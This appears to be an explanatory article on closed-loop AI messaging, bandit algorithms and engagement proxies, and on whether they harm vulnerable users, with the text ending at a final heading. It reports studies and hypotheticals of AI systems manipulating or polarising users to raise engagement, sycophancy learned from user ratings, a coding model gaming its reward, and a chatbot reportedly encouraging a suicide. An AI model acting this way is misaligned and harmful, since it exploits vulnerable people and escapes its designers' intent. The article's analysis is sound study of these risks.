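# Real-time adaptive AI messaging and engagement optimisation: can closed feedback loops intensify harm to vulnerable users?

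## How adaptive messaging differs from a recommendation feed

A recommendation feed picks videos, songs or posts that other people made. A notification system chooses when to send a notification and how to word it. A chatbot built on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text, writes each reply from scratch. Any of these can form a closed feedback loop, in which the system acts on a person, measures the response and uses it to choose its next action. In adaptive messaging, the action is a message chosen or written for one person and changed based on that person's responses.

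A system that keeps doing whatever gets a response may worsen loneliness or distress if those feelings make some people respond more. Some writers draw on control theory, the engineering of self-correcting machines, to argue that conversational AI makes this a new hazard. How new it is depends on how earlier systems worked, and large recommendation feeds have adapted to live behaviour for years. The common contrast between "static" recommendation and adaptive chatbots is therefore misleading.

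### Four systems

The simplest system is a fixed list of reminders that a company sends to everyone who signed up, for example on day one, day three and day seven. In *Agentic Personalisation of Cross-Channel Marketing Experiences* (2025), a three-week experiment on 6.4 million users of a multi-service app, the comparison group received roughly this kind of message, with standard wording and timing tuned to the population as a whole. Staff may study the response rates and rewrite the list, but a user's actions don't change the next message they receive.

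The next type is a feed ranked by a model trained earlier. The model is a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, which engineers set by training it on past records of who watched what. They then freeze the weights until the next training run. The frozen model scores the available items for each user and puts the highest-scoring ones at the top. The feed can still respond to what a user has just done, because each request can include the user's recent history as an input. Watching three cat videos can therefore bring up a fourth without any change to the weights.

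A third kind of system also updates its weights, and does so within minutes. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes one at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. The system logs what users do and the model's inputs at the time, joins the two into training examples, adjusts the weights on them, and sends the changed weights to the machines that serve users. It sends the weights tied to particular users and items about once a minute, but sends the shared part of the network only once a day because that part changes slowly. In a live test on an advertising model, continuous training beat batch training by 14 to 18% on each of seven days, measured by how reliably the model ranked what people clicked above what they ignored. On a public dataset of ad clicks, the gain was under half a point out of 100, so the value of speed seems to depend heavily on the setting.

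By 2026, several large services use fast retraining of this kind. Yandex's music service delivers new weights every 10 minutes, according to the *Sona Technical Report* (2026), and the median delay between a listener's action and a model trained on it is 45 minutes. On smart speakers, where music starts without the listener choosing anything, the new recommender raised active users by 4.5% and listening time by 6.3%, though these gains came from the whole redesign, not from fast retraining alone. *TAGR* (2026) describes how the Chinese video company Kuaishou also trains continually on streaming feedback to choose live-stream advertisements for more than 400 million daily users.

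The fourth system writes a new message for one person, using whatever information it has about them, rather than selecting from existing content. The person's reply then becomes part of the input for the next message.

| | Fixed list | Feed, model trained earlier | Feed, retrained within minutes | System that writes for one person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it can show | A few prepared messages | Existing items | Existing items | Any text the model can produce |
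| What it observes | Nothing about the individual | Clicks, skips, viewing time | Clicks, skips, viewing time | The person's own words, plus timing and length of replies |
| How fast it updates | When staff rewrite it | Inputs at each request; weights at the next training run | Inputs at each request; weights in minutes to an hour | Inputs at each turn; weights in hours at the fastest, often much longer |
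| Whether it remembers | No | A log of actions | A log of actions | The conversation, and stored notes if memory is on |

Recommendation feeds retrain faster than chatbots. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a language model for programmers, built by the software company Cursor, that learns from live users and can be updated every five hours. That is fast for a language model but several times slower than Yandex's recommender.

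### What writing the message adds

A recommendation feed can only offer the best match among items that already exist. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation as Generation*, gave this as their reason for building a Kuaishou system that generates advertising videos to fit a user's inferred interests. The system raised ad revenue by about 1% over a recommender that used the same method of describing videos but did not generate any. When no suitable video exists, the system shows the user the closest stored one and queues the missing one for production, so it does not work in real time.

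Push notifications have also moved only partway towards adaptive messaging. In the Kuaishou system described in *PushGen* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes several texts per video in set styles such as suspense or emotion, and a second model picks the one likely to draw more clicks. This fits the text to the video, not to the reader. A later Kuaishou system, described in *PushDualGen* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026), uses click history to choose the video for each of nearly a billion users, and treats the accompanying text as an explanation it can skip. Combining the two would produce notifications written for individual users at enormous scale, but neither paper reports doing that. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) describes the boundary between selecting items and creating them as "progressively blurring", which seems fair.

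Chatbots can hold a dialogue with the user, which a recommendation feed cannot. A user might skip a video because of boredom, bad sound or a doorbell, and the feed's data doesn't show which. A chatbot can ask, and it can use whatever answer the user gives. *When More Data Is Not Enough* (2026) explains that in older systems, engineers had to anticipate each kind of fact and build it into the software before it could affect anything. A generative system can take in a fact stated in plain language, such as "my sister stopped calling after the funeral", at the moment of reply. The same paper warns that more context can backfire, because a generative system is not limited to the parts of the context its provider meant it to use.

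People tell chatbots a good deal, and some products encourage this. *Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026) defines a companion chatbot as a product built around a persistent character and a continuing relationship instead of a task. Companies may also use what people say outside the conversation. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta had taken a first large step towards making chats with its AI assistant part of its advertising business. Chatbots can also start the exchange. Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages* described a trial in which chatbots follow up on earlier conversations, with user retention among the stated aims.

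None of this makes feeds ignorant. Months of viewing history may reveal things a person would never type.

### How an algorithm learns which text works

Many messaging systems use a bandit algorithm, a method that falls between the fixed list and the free-writing chatbot. The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits. A gambler facing several machines has to divide the coins between trying them all and playing the one that has paid best so far.

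A hypothetical language-learning app has two reminder texts, "Your lesson is ready" and "We haven't seen you in a while. Everything OK?" It sends each to 100 people, and 6 open the first while 9 open the second. Three extra opens is weak evidence, and Thompson sampling, a common bandit method, acts on it in proportion to its strength. For each text, the algorithm keeps a probability distribution over plausible open rates, which is wide when there is little data. If it starts with no preference among rates, the distributions after these sends are Beta(7, 95) and Beta(10, 92), where the first number is opens plus one and the second is non-opens plus one. For every new send, the algorithm draws one rate at random from each distribution and uses the text with the higher draw.

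The second text wins that draw about 78% of the time, so if the app sends 1,000 reminders the next day, roughly 780 carry the second text and 220 the first. Suppose people open 70 of the 780 and 13 of the 220, about the same rates as before. On the third day the second text's share rises to about 95%, without anyone at the company deciding to change it.

Now let the algorithm also receive the hour, which makes it a contextual bandit: one that learns which option works best for which kind of person or moment. Say half of the original sends went out in the afternoon and half after midnight, with these results:

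| | Opens, afternoon | Opens, after midnight |
|---|---|---|
| "Your lesson is ready" | 5 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| "We haven't seen you in a while. Everything OK?" | 3 of 50 | 6 of 50 |

The totals are still 6 and 9, but with separate tallies the first text gets about 75% of the next afternoon's sends, and the second gets about 97% of the sends after midnight. The text that wins overall is probably the wrong choice during the day.

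Adding each user's history would create too many tallies to keep, so practical systems fit a formula that predicts the reward from each message. *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (2025) describes this process for four types of health message. The algorithm receives a description of the person's current context, including factors such as their confidence in being able to exercise. It draws a plausible set of weights for the formula, computes the expected reward of each message type, sends the type with the highest, and updates its estimates based on the outcome. In the invented app, such a formula could learn to strongly favour the second text for anyone active after midnight three nights running. It would not record that these people may be lonely, only that people with that pattern open that text. Systems can learn timing the same way. *LLM-Based Intelligent Notification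 Composition* (2026) describes bandits that find each person's best delivery hour, with the language app Duolingo as a real example.

A bandit algorithm's results are limited by the options it is given. In a push-notification test in *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (2026), the algorithm chose among five messages and sent 10% at random to keep learning. It had no effect on business results, because the five messages performed about equally for the users who mattered most to sales. A system that writes its own messages would not be limited to those five.

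### Engagement and other stand-ins

A message open is a proxy, a measurable quantity optimised in place of what the company or the user wants. Most of the usage measures that companies call engagement are also proxies, such as session length, replies, reactions and return visits. Their definitions can be quite arbitrary. *RECAP* (2026), for example, counts a view as "effective" if it lasts more than 7 seconds or reaches the end, a rule taken from a working short-video service.

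A proxy such as app opens can rise much more than the goal it stands for. Jeunen, Hanna and Wheeler (2026), in *Sustained Impact of Agentic Personalisation in Marketing*, followed messages to 8.8 million lapsed users of a delivery app. A bandit algorithm assembled each message from parts that marketers had written and chose the time and channel. During the first four months, it raised the number of days on which users opened the app from a notification by 65%, but raised the number of days on which they completed a target action, such as a purchase, by only 0.3%. The researchers work for the company that supplies the system, so they had little reason to understate the second figure.

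Worse, optimising a proxy can work against the real goal. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* also describes a fast reward signal that would have steered the algorithm against the company's goal if the team had not checked it before launch. Bie and colleagues noticed that naming a pop idol or quoting a specific number often raises clicks sharply. Training the writing model directly on predicted clicks risked teaching it to invent such details, so they used the predictions only to choose among finished texts.

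### Three loops, and which of them change the model

The loop within a conversation works through the chat history and stored memory. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) defines personalisation as a process in which a system adapts its behaviour using information it has or can infer about an individual user. In its experiment, the model's instructions included either a running summary of earlier sessions or a summary of a questionnaire. Neither version changed the model's weights, so without the summary the user would get the same model as everyone else. This loop runs in seconds, and it is what most people mean when they say a chatbot has "got to know" them.

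The loop through training changes the model for everyone. The usual method is reinforcement learning, which makes a system more likely to repeat actions that earned a high score. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the steps. The model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and the update makes high-rated responses more likely and low-rated ones less likely. People cannot rate every response, so companies often train a reward model, a second model that predicts the score a response would get. They can use it to train the first model or, as at Kuaishou, only to filter its output.

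Users give explicit feedback, such as a rating or a correction, and implicit feedback through behaviour, such as a click, a skip or time spent. Explicit feedback is scarce. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a dataset of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations in which only 3.89% contained any feedback. This presumably makes implicit signals attractive, since every user leaves them. OpenAI nevertheless added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal in an April 2025 update, which it soon withdrew. Cursor also turns users' responses into reward signals. Part of the reward depends on the edits the model makes to users' code. The model lost no points for code it had not written, so it began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, until the team changed the reward. How far companies reward chatbots for engagement, and how this affects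 the chatbots, is disputed.

In the product-testing loop, a company gives different versions to different users and keeps the one that scores better on its metrics. OpenAI describes such a test as a routine step before release, with measures that include ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The test doesn't change any version's weights, but it determines which version the company keeps, so engagement can shape a chatbot even if no engagement data is used in training. But choosing among a few finished versions is a much less precise way to shape a chatbot than training.

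The bandit sits between these last two. Reactions from all users change its estimates, while the texts stay the same.

### Who is vulnerable, and when

A vulnerable user is a person more likely than most to be harmed by a given influence. The cause may be a lasting condition (such as depression or a psychotic disorder), a passing state (such as exhaustion or panic) or a situation (such as a recent bereavement or a move to a city where one knows nobody). Age matters too, since adolescents are more sensitive to reward and to the judgement of peers. CFG's *How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society*, part of a think-tank report, treats vulnerability as a gradient along which all users fall, and adds that circumstances can move people who would not normally count as at risk onto its steeper part. This matters for adaptive systems in particular because a date of birth on a sign-up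 form reveals age, but a passing state can come and go within a night and would show in the user's behaviour.

Mara, an invented user, is 34 and has no diagnosis. She moved cities after a separation and has hardly slept for three nights. At 2 a.m., she picks up her phone.

The fixed list does nothing. Its next reminder arrives at nine in the morning, as it does for everyone.

On the feed with the older model, Mara watches a clip about a break-up to the end. The clip is added to her history, and the feed then shows her more like it because earlier users with similar histories kept watching. It can show her only what somebody has uploaded. The feed that retrains within minutes starts out the same way, but by 3 a.m. it has retrained on her behaviour and that of everyone else awake. A clip that is becoming popular with sleepless users therefore reaches her that night instead of the next day,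 though the difference may be slight for Mara herself.

Then she opens a chatbot and types that she can't sleep and nobody has called all week. The chatbot responds to what she wrote, and might suggest that she call the sister she mentioned on Sunday, or put the phone in another room and try to rest. Or it might tell her that it is always there and ask her to say more. Her words and the stored notes make either reply possible, and the model's training and testing make one more likely. If memory is on, tomorrow's conversation can pick up where this one stopped.

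At ten past two the language app asks whether everything is OK. She opens it, and the after-midnight tally goes up by one.

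## The argument that a closed loop is a new hazard

The hypothetical language app's algorithm learned to message lonely people after midnight by tracking how often messages were opened, without anyone at the company deciding that it should. A closed loop could also be dangerous more directly, because an advertiser or fraudster who wants to steer someone can now use a machine to do it in conversation.

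### The user as a house, the chatbot as a thermostat

In *The Manipulation Problem*, Louis Rosenberg (2023), an augmented-reality researcher and chief scientist of Unanimous AI, explains deliberate steering in terms of control theory. A thermostat has a target temperature, a thermometer and control of a heater. When the house is too cold, the thermostat turns on the heater, and the thermometer then shows whether that was enough.

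In Rosenberg's version, the user takes the place of the house. The target is an "influence objective", such as getting the user to buy a particular car. The thermometer becomes whatever the system can observe, which means the user's words and, on a device with a microphone and camera, tone of voice, facial expression and even pupil size. A generative model takes the place of the thermostat and runs through four steps:

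1. It presents the user with something meant to influence them.
2. It detects the user's reaction.
3. It adjusts its tactics to have more effect.
4. It repeats these steps until it reaches the objective.

Rosenberg remarks that people usually just call this a conversation.

The scenarios illustrating the argument are hypothetical. *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (Rosenberg, 2026) describes a man who wants a new car and is sitting in a coffeehouse wearing augmented-reality glasses, which add computer-generated objects to what he sees. While he looks away, the system adds a lifelike couple to the next table. They make small talk until his gaze or a slight smile shows that he is listening, then start saying how happy they are with their new car. If he perks up when they mention the engine, they say more about performance. If his attention fades when they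 mention the sound system, they change the subject. He never speaks to them, and he doesn't know that a carmaker has paid for the conversation.

Rosenberg points to *Privacy Lost*, a short film from 2023 in which a couple and their son wear AI glasses in a restaurant. Each sees a different virtual waiter, designed to appeal to that person, which reads their face to sell them more. In *Conversational Agents And the Ethical Risks of Human Manipulation*, Rosenberg imagines the same technique in politics. An agent spreading a false story about a candidate picks a casual or formal style to suit the listener, works out whether the listener's resistance is factual or emotional, and answers accordingly. Over many conversations, it learns whether using facts, appealing to emotion or playing on insecurities works best on that person.

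Human salespeople also read faces and change their pitch. Rosenberg replies that a machine could detect expressions too subtle for a person to notice and remember what worked on each customer. It could also appear as a new character each time, so the customer would seem to meet strangers while the company kept a single record. The customer can learn nothing from the character's face, because the software makes up its expressions. The point about records seems the strongest, since keeping them requires no special sensors and chatbots with memory already store notes about their users.

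*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), written mostly at Google DeepMind, also counts real-time adjustment as part of a new kind of risk. It adds that long conversations let influence build up in steps too small to notice, and that there are too many exchanges for people to review. Nobody is present to overhear a private chat, as a shop manager might overhear a salesperson bullying a confused customer.

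The thermostat comparison holds only if the controller works. A heater reliably warms a house, but researchers have to measure whether a change of tactics reliably influences a person. The loop is also not harmful in itself. Rosenberg (2026), in *AIs Are Not Jobsian Bicycles of the Mind*, would allow closed-loop influence in medicine, health and education, case by case, if the user opts in. So the objection is mainly to loops that serve somebody else's goal.

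Some parts of such a system now exist. When the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 cut the cost of running such agents, Rosenberg predicted in VentureBeat's *Like it or not, AI is learning how to influence you* that they would become a new form of targeted media by the end of the year. Kopp (2026), in *The Persuasion Pipeline*, a report for the advocacy group Center for Digital Democracy, surveyed nine companies and found that seven were confirmed or likely to be placing ads in AI chats, using chats to target ads elsewhere, or both. Kopp also describes these systems as already adjusting their persuasive approach to a user's hesitations, but the survey figure shows only that companies have a commercial reason to close the loop.

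### When the user's state affects the reward

The other argument needs no advertiser or fraudster, only a system that earns reward from how people respond. Engineers usually train such a system to maximise its total reward over a number of steps, called the horizon. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, write this total in a way that includes the user's state of mind. Slightly simplified, the expected total over *n* steps is:

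E[ R(θ₁, a₁) + R(θ₂, a₂) + … + R(θₙ, aₙ) ]

Here aₜ is the system's action at step t, θₜ is the user's state at that step (including preferences, beliefs and emotions), R is the reward, and E is the average over random outcomes. The user's next state, θₜ₊₁, depends partly on aₜ. Each action therefore affects the total reward through both the immediate reward and the user's next state. If some states bring in more reward than others, the system can increase its total by moving the user into one of them.

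An example with invented numbers shows how this can go wrong. A company scores a chatbot on how many messages a user sends. If the chatbot soothes a calm user, the user sends 2 messages that day and stays calm. If it provokes a calm user, the user sends only 1 message that day but has a 50% chance of being distressed from the next day on. A distressed user sends 5 messages a day, whatever the chatbot does.

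On the first day, soothing produces an average of 2 messages per user and provoking produces 1. But if the chatbot provokes, half of its users are distressed on the second day, and the average rises to 3. On the third day, three quarters are distressed and the average is 4. The average keeps rising towards 5, and the total over ten days is about 42 messages per user, against 20 for soothing. The last column of the table changes one assumption, so that 5% of distressed users give up on the chatbot for good each day.

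| Days counted | Soothe every day | Provoke until distressed | Provoke, and 5% of distressed users leave each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 8 | 7.9 |
| 10 | 20 | 42 | 35 |
| 100 | 200 | 492 | 101 |

The result depends most on distressed people sending more messages than calm ones. The difference can be small, since over ten days provoking people produces more messages as long as distressed people send more than about 2.25 a day. If distress makes people go quiet, the incentive vanishes. How long the distress lasts matters less. Even if it always passes after one day, provoking people still produces more messages over ten days, about 22 compared with 20. People leaving matters a great deal, but only to a company that measures messages over a long enough period to notice the loss.

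The company also has to reward the number of messages rather than, for example, what users think of the chatbot a month later. The chatbot has to try provoking people often enough to discover that this increases the number of messages, and its training has to attribute next week's messages to today's action. The bandit in the language app counts only whether someone opens the message it has just sent, so with these numbers it would learn to soothe users.

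Carroll and colleagues give their own example of a system that can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The system loses 100 points for the first conspiracy video, which Bob hates, but gains 100 for each further one once he is converted. As in the toy case, influencing the user brings no net gain over two steps and a net gain from the third. They also prove a more general result for simple settings in which a user can move from one state to another but never back. If the long-run average reward after the move is higher than the system could ever get without it, then over a long enough horizon every optimal strategy moves the user.

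Short horizons also carry risks. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, clickbait earns more clicks today but makes users lose trust in the recommendations. A system that optimises only for the next step will always choose clickbait, but one with a longer horizon will not. According to the researchers, this was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. The last column of the toy table shows both effects, with provoking worse over one day, better over ten and worse again over a hundred.

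### Do learning algorithms find the incentive?

An incentive affects a system's behaviour only if the system learns in training to act on it. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, pointed out that a recommender scored on predicting clicks can improve its score either by predicting better or by changing its users until they are easier to predict. They reduced the problem to a small game with two moves. One move, which represents changing the users, loses half a point now but adds a full point in the next round. The researchers wanted their algorithms to avoid this move, so they trained them to maximise only the current round's score, and this mostly worked.

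Then they added an outer loop, which trained many copies in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with duplicates of the best. Large groups of copies now often learned to make the investment, although each copy's own training still ignored the future. One type of short-sighted algorithm learned to do so in three runs out of five even without the outer loop. In a simulated news service, the outer loop also made users' interests drift faster and further.

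The outer loop looks a lot like product testing. A company that compares a soothing chatbot with a provoking one will keep the soothing one if the test lasts a day and the provoking one if it lasts ten days, even if its engineers never trained either version to account for longer-term effects.

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) uses the term "user tampering" for a recommender's manipulation of people's opinions as part of a strategy for long-term engagement. In the paper's simulation, an algorithm recommends 30 political articles to each user, from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources. Seeing articles from the opposing side makes a simulated user more likely to click on their own side's articles later. With left-wing users, the algorithm learned to spend roughly the first quarter of the session finding out what they liked. It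 then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked, and spent the second half collecting clicks from users who were now more left-wing. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It could not polarise the centrist user, and recommended what that user already liked.

For comparison, Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote a crude strategy that recommended at random for ten articles and then stuck with whichever source had done best. It performed about as well as the polarising strategy. They find this worrying because training repeatedly produced the harmful strategy when a harmless one was nearly as good. The result also means that tampering improved the algorithm's performance very little.

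The gain was larger in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), where simulated users gradually adopt whatever preferences are easiest to satisfy. A recommender that planned ahead scored 7.49 for engagement, against 5.71 for a short-sighted one. But measured by users' initial preferences, its choices scored −0.08, against 1.99. The short-sighted recommender also shifted users' preferences, though by less.

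The three studies are good evidence that ordinary learning algorithms will find a way to increase their reward by changing people if one exists. But in all three, the researchers programmed the simulated users to be open to influence, so the results are no evidence that real users respond like this. According to the 2022 paper, nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence recommenders have in practice.

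### Can a system manipulate without intending to?

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) identifies four features of manipulation, which different definitions combine in different ways. The toy chatbot shows most of them.

| Mark | Meaning | The toy chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Influencing the person increases the system's reward in training | Yes over ten days, no over one |
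| Intent | The behaviour reflects some reasoning or planning about how it serves a goal | Depends on the algorithm |
| Covertness | The person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them | Yes, unless somebody tells the user |
| Harm | The person is worse off than if the system had not acted | Yes, the user is distressed |

Manipulation differs from persuasion and coercion in being covert. Carroll and colleagues call influence persuasion if the person knows about it and accepts it, and coercion if the person knows about it and does not accept it. But people can be unaware of many things, such as how a company trained a chatbot or that they are talking to one at all, and it isn't clear which of these should make the influence count as covert.

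Harm is even harder to judge, because influence can change the standard people judge it by. In a hypothetical from the 2024 paper, Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for junk food. The company has trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health achieves this better than nagging her about vegetables. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling content, which would have horrified her when she made the request.

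The argument for requiring intent is that it excludes accidents. An algorithm that tries things at random will eventually upset somebody, and calling that manipulation seems excessive. But researchers have no agreed way to measure intent in an AI system, so *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) defines manipulation without it. El-Sayed and colleagues also leave intent out, defining manipulative outputs as those likely to sway people by exploiting cognitive biases or misrepresenting information, in ways that damage their ability to decide for themselves. In financial regulation, market manipulation requires intent in the United States but not in the United Kingdom.

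For closed loops, the definitions without intent seem more useful, and under them a system with no intentions can manipulate people. The toy chatbot keeps provoking people because provoking them has worked, which distinguishes its behaviour from an accident. Kasirzadeh and Evans offer a way to check for this without deciding whether a model plans anything. They compare the strategy a system has learned with the one it would have learned if its actions could not change users' preferences. If the two differ, the system is exploiting its influence. Intent still matters for blame, but the relevant intent is the company's. Carroll and colleagues stress that designers remain responsible for the safety of their systems, however unpredictable those systems become.

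### Hypothetical cases involving vulnerable people

Fraud is the simplest case because the fraudster already intends harm. Rosenberg suggests that an adaptive agent could talk someone into a scam just as it could sell them a car. To gain the victim's trust, it might blend some of their features into its own face or copy a relative's voice. Rosenberg cites research in which people trusted an artificial face more when it contained a little of their own. That supports the claim about faces, but Rosenberg offers only an argument, and no recorded case, for the central claim that an agent could read a victim's doubts and adjust its story until they send the money.

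El-Sayed and colleagues imagine an AI that manipulates a person into believing they have no friends, which leads the person to self-harm. They also cite a press report about a Belgian man who died by suicide after talking for six weeks to a chatbot that reportedly encouraged him to end his life. The report doesn't show that the chatbot gained anything by encouraging him, or that he would otherwise have lived. Such a case could also occur without an incentive, since a chatbot that merely agrees with a despairing person may amplify what they already believe.

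In the last case, from the 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues, a company builds a therapy chatbot for a user called Charlie. The company learns what Charlie approves of, then trains the chatbot to earn that approval over long simulated conversations. Charlie currently endorses some unhealthy ways of thinking, so the chatbot encourages them, even though Charlie would have come to question them if left alone. Parts of this have happened. OpenAI used thumbs-up ratings as a training signal in 2025, and in one experiment models learned to single out the 2% of simulated users who rewarded harmful replies. Training a therapy chatbot on one patient's approval is still a thought experiment, and Carroll and colleagues name no product that does it.

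## The arguments that the danger is overstated or lies elsewhere

The case against closed loops relies on simulated users, imagined scenarios and a few real tragedies that are hard to interpret. Some sceptics think that the danger is exaggerated and that most of the people involved would have felt and acted much the same without a chatbot. Others accept that adaptive systems can do harm, but blame what companies design them to maximise. On that view, the loop itself is neutral and can provide help when somebody needs it.

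### Earlier panics about new media

In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston published a study of hundreds of children aged 6 to 16. She concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the cinema, and that the heavier consumers were more nervous, slept worse and had poorer health. The number of radio sets in America had grown from 6,000 in 1922 to 44 million in 1940. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) opens with Preston's study because hardly anyone worries about radio now.

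Orben describes a four-stage cycle. People become alarmed about a new technology, often because they link it to a trend that already worries them. Politicians take up the cause and pass the question to scientists. The scientists have no theory from the last panic to build on, so they start again by asking whether the technology as a whole harms children as a whole. Before they have a usable answer, a newer technology arrives and the worry shifts to it. In the 1950s, the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for juvenile delinquency and helped bring in restrictive laws. Adolescent aggression remained a problem, and people later blamed it on video games and song lyrics.

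*When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* extends the argument to AI, noting that portable cameras and drones also set off panics about privacy before people got used to them. According to *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous*, people who have experience with a technology are less inclined to believe that it corrupts the young. Experience may correct a mistaken belief, or people may stop noticing a harm they live with.

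This history is a good reason not to treat alarm as evidence, but it doesn't show that chatbots are safe, because a list of fears that now look silly leaves out any that turned out to be right. Orben's paper warns that a truly harmful technology will eventually arrive, and that by the time researchers have proof, society may depend on it too heavily to change it. It advises them to study whatever sets a technology apart, in a specified group and over a specified time. Applied to chatbots, this means asking whether a chatbot that adapts to a distressed person's replies leaves them more distressed after a week, rather than whether chatbots harm people in general.

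### Delusions about radio, television and chatbots

Psychiatrists make a more specific version of this argument, which is that people with psychosis build their delusions out of the technology around them. Carlbring and Andersson (2025), in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, point out that patients in different decades have believed that the radio, the television or a website was sending them personal messages. *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* lists more recent forms, including hacked phones, microchips in the brain and the belief that one's life is a secretly filmed reality show. Someone who now believes that ChatGPT has chosen them for a mission might have believed the same of a newsreader in 1960. Television supplied the content of such delusions without necessarily causing the illness, and chatbots may do the same.

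A researcher interviewed by the Harvard Gazette (2026) distinguishes between a chatbot triggering psychosis in a person with no history of it and a chatbot worsening symptoms a patient already had. The researcher thinks triggering is possible but very hard to prove, especially from media accounts.

Even a full transcript may not show whether a chatbot made someone worse. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) favour the view that chatbots and users influence each other, but they set out the rival explanation fairly. To know whether a reply that encourages a delusion did harm, however damning it looks, one has to compare it with what a different reply would have done, and contradicting a delusion often doesn't work either.

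The comparison is weakest on interactivity, because a television never answered a patient who thought it was speaking to them. Carlbring and Andersson themselves acknowledge that this is a critical difference, and say that current models too often agree with users when they should be testing beliefs against reality. In *Characterizing the spiral*, Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) go further and suggest that AI may help to construct a delusion through endless personalised replies, though they offer this as a research framework, not a finding. The history of radio and television is therefore evidence against the idea that chatbots have created a new illness, but much weaker evidence against the idea that they make an old one worse.

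### Which came first, the distress or the chatbot?

Distressed people may seek out chatbots, which would produce a correlation between heavy use and distress even if chatbots had no effect. Suppose that 200 people out of 1,000 are lonely, and that a companion chatbot does not change how lonely anyone is. Half of the lonely people talk to it every day, and so do a tenth of the others. There are then 100 lonely daily users and 80 who are not lonely, so 56% of daily users are lonely, compared with 12% of everyone else.

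Some support for this explanation comes from researchers who worry about chatbots. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) argue that a chatbot and a vulnerable user can strengthen each other's false beliefs. They also observe that people with psychiatric diagnoses are more often isolated, and that isolation leads to longer and more frequent chatbot use. Socially anxious people may prefer a chatbot because it won't reject them. In two studies by OpenAI and MIT that linked heavy use to loneliness and dependence, the most isolated participants accounted for the bad outcomes.

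Causation can run both ways. Loneliness may lead someone to use a chatbot that then makes them lonelier, which is the loop that critics fear. Researchers can begin to separate the two effects by following the same people over time or by assigning chatbot use at random, as some studies of companion users do.

Reverse causation would still leave reason for concern. If vulnerable people seek out these products, they make up an unusually large share of users, so even a slight harmful effect would fall on those least able to bear it.

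### How many deaths to expect anyway

A product with a billion users will have users who die by suicide every week, whatever it does. The World Health Organization estimates that 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021, the latest year covered by WHO's *Mental Health, Brain Health and Substance Use*. Newer estimates, for 2023, are still listed as forthcoming in WHO's *World Health Statistics 2026* (2026). The worldwide rate for 2021 was 8.9 per 100,000 people, according to UN News (2025). For a billion weekly users, this gives:

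1,000,000,000 × 8.9 ÷ 100,000 = 89,000 deaths a year

89,000 ÷ 52 ≈ 1,700 deaths a week

If ChatGPT had no effect and its users resembled the world's population, about 1,700 of them would die by suicide each week. ChatGPT now has about 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Press.pl's *OpenAI*, which raises the figure to roughly 2,050. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar estimate in an interview covered by Fortune (2025). He started from 15,000 suicides a week worldwide, assumed that a tenth of these people used ChatGPT, and arrived at 1,500. He concluded that the company had probably failed to save them, not that it was blameless.

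Signs of distress call for the same caution, because any product with so many users can be expected to have many who are distressed. Platformer, a technology newsletter, calculated from OpenAI's figures that 1.2 million people a week were having conversations that indicated plans to harm themselves, at a time when ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users. It also noted that the mental health crisis is older than ChatGPT, and that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024.

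The calculation cannot show that the product caused no deaths, because it assumes the product has no effect and works out what we would then expect to see. If a chatbot led to 50 additional suicides a week, or 2,600 a year, that would be a catastrophe for any consumer product, but it would raise the weekly total only from about 1,700 to 1,750.

Nobody could detect a 3% rise against such an uncertain baseline. UN News gives regional suicide rates from 4.0 per 100,000 in the Eastern Mediterranean to 11.5 in Africa, which would mean about 770 to 2,200 deaths a week among a billion users. Men die by suicide at more than twice the rate of women, according to IASP's *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025), so the baseline also depends on the mix of men and women among users. WHO has good death registration data for only 86 of the 183 countries it covers,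 and relies on modelling for the rest, where about 61% of suicides occur.

Even if the number of suicides among chatbot users exactly matched the base rate, that would prove little, because a chatbot could talk some people out of suicide and push others towards it. The base rate also has almost no bearing on an individual death, for which the evidence is what the person wrote to the chatbot, what it replied and what happened next.

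### Adults who want these systems

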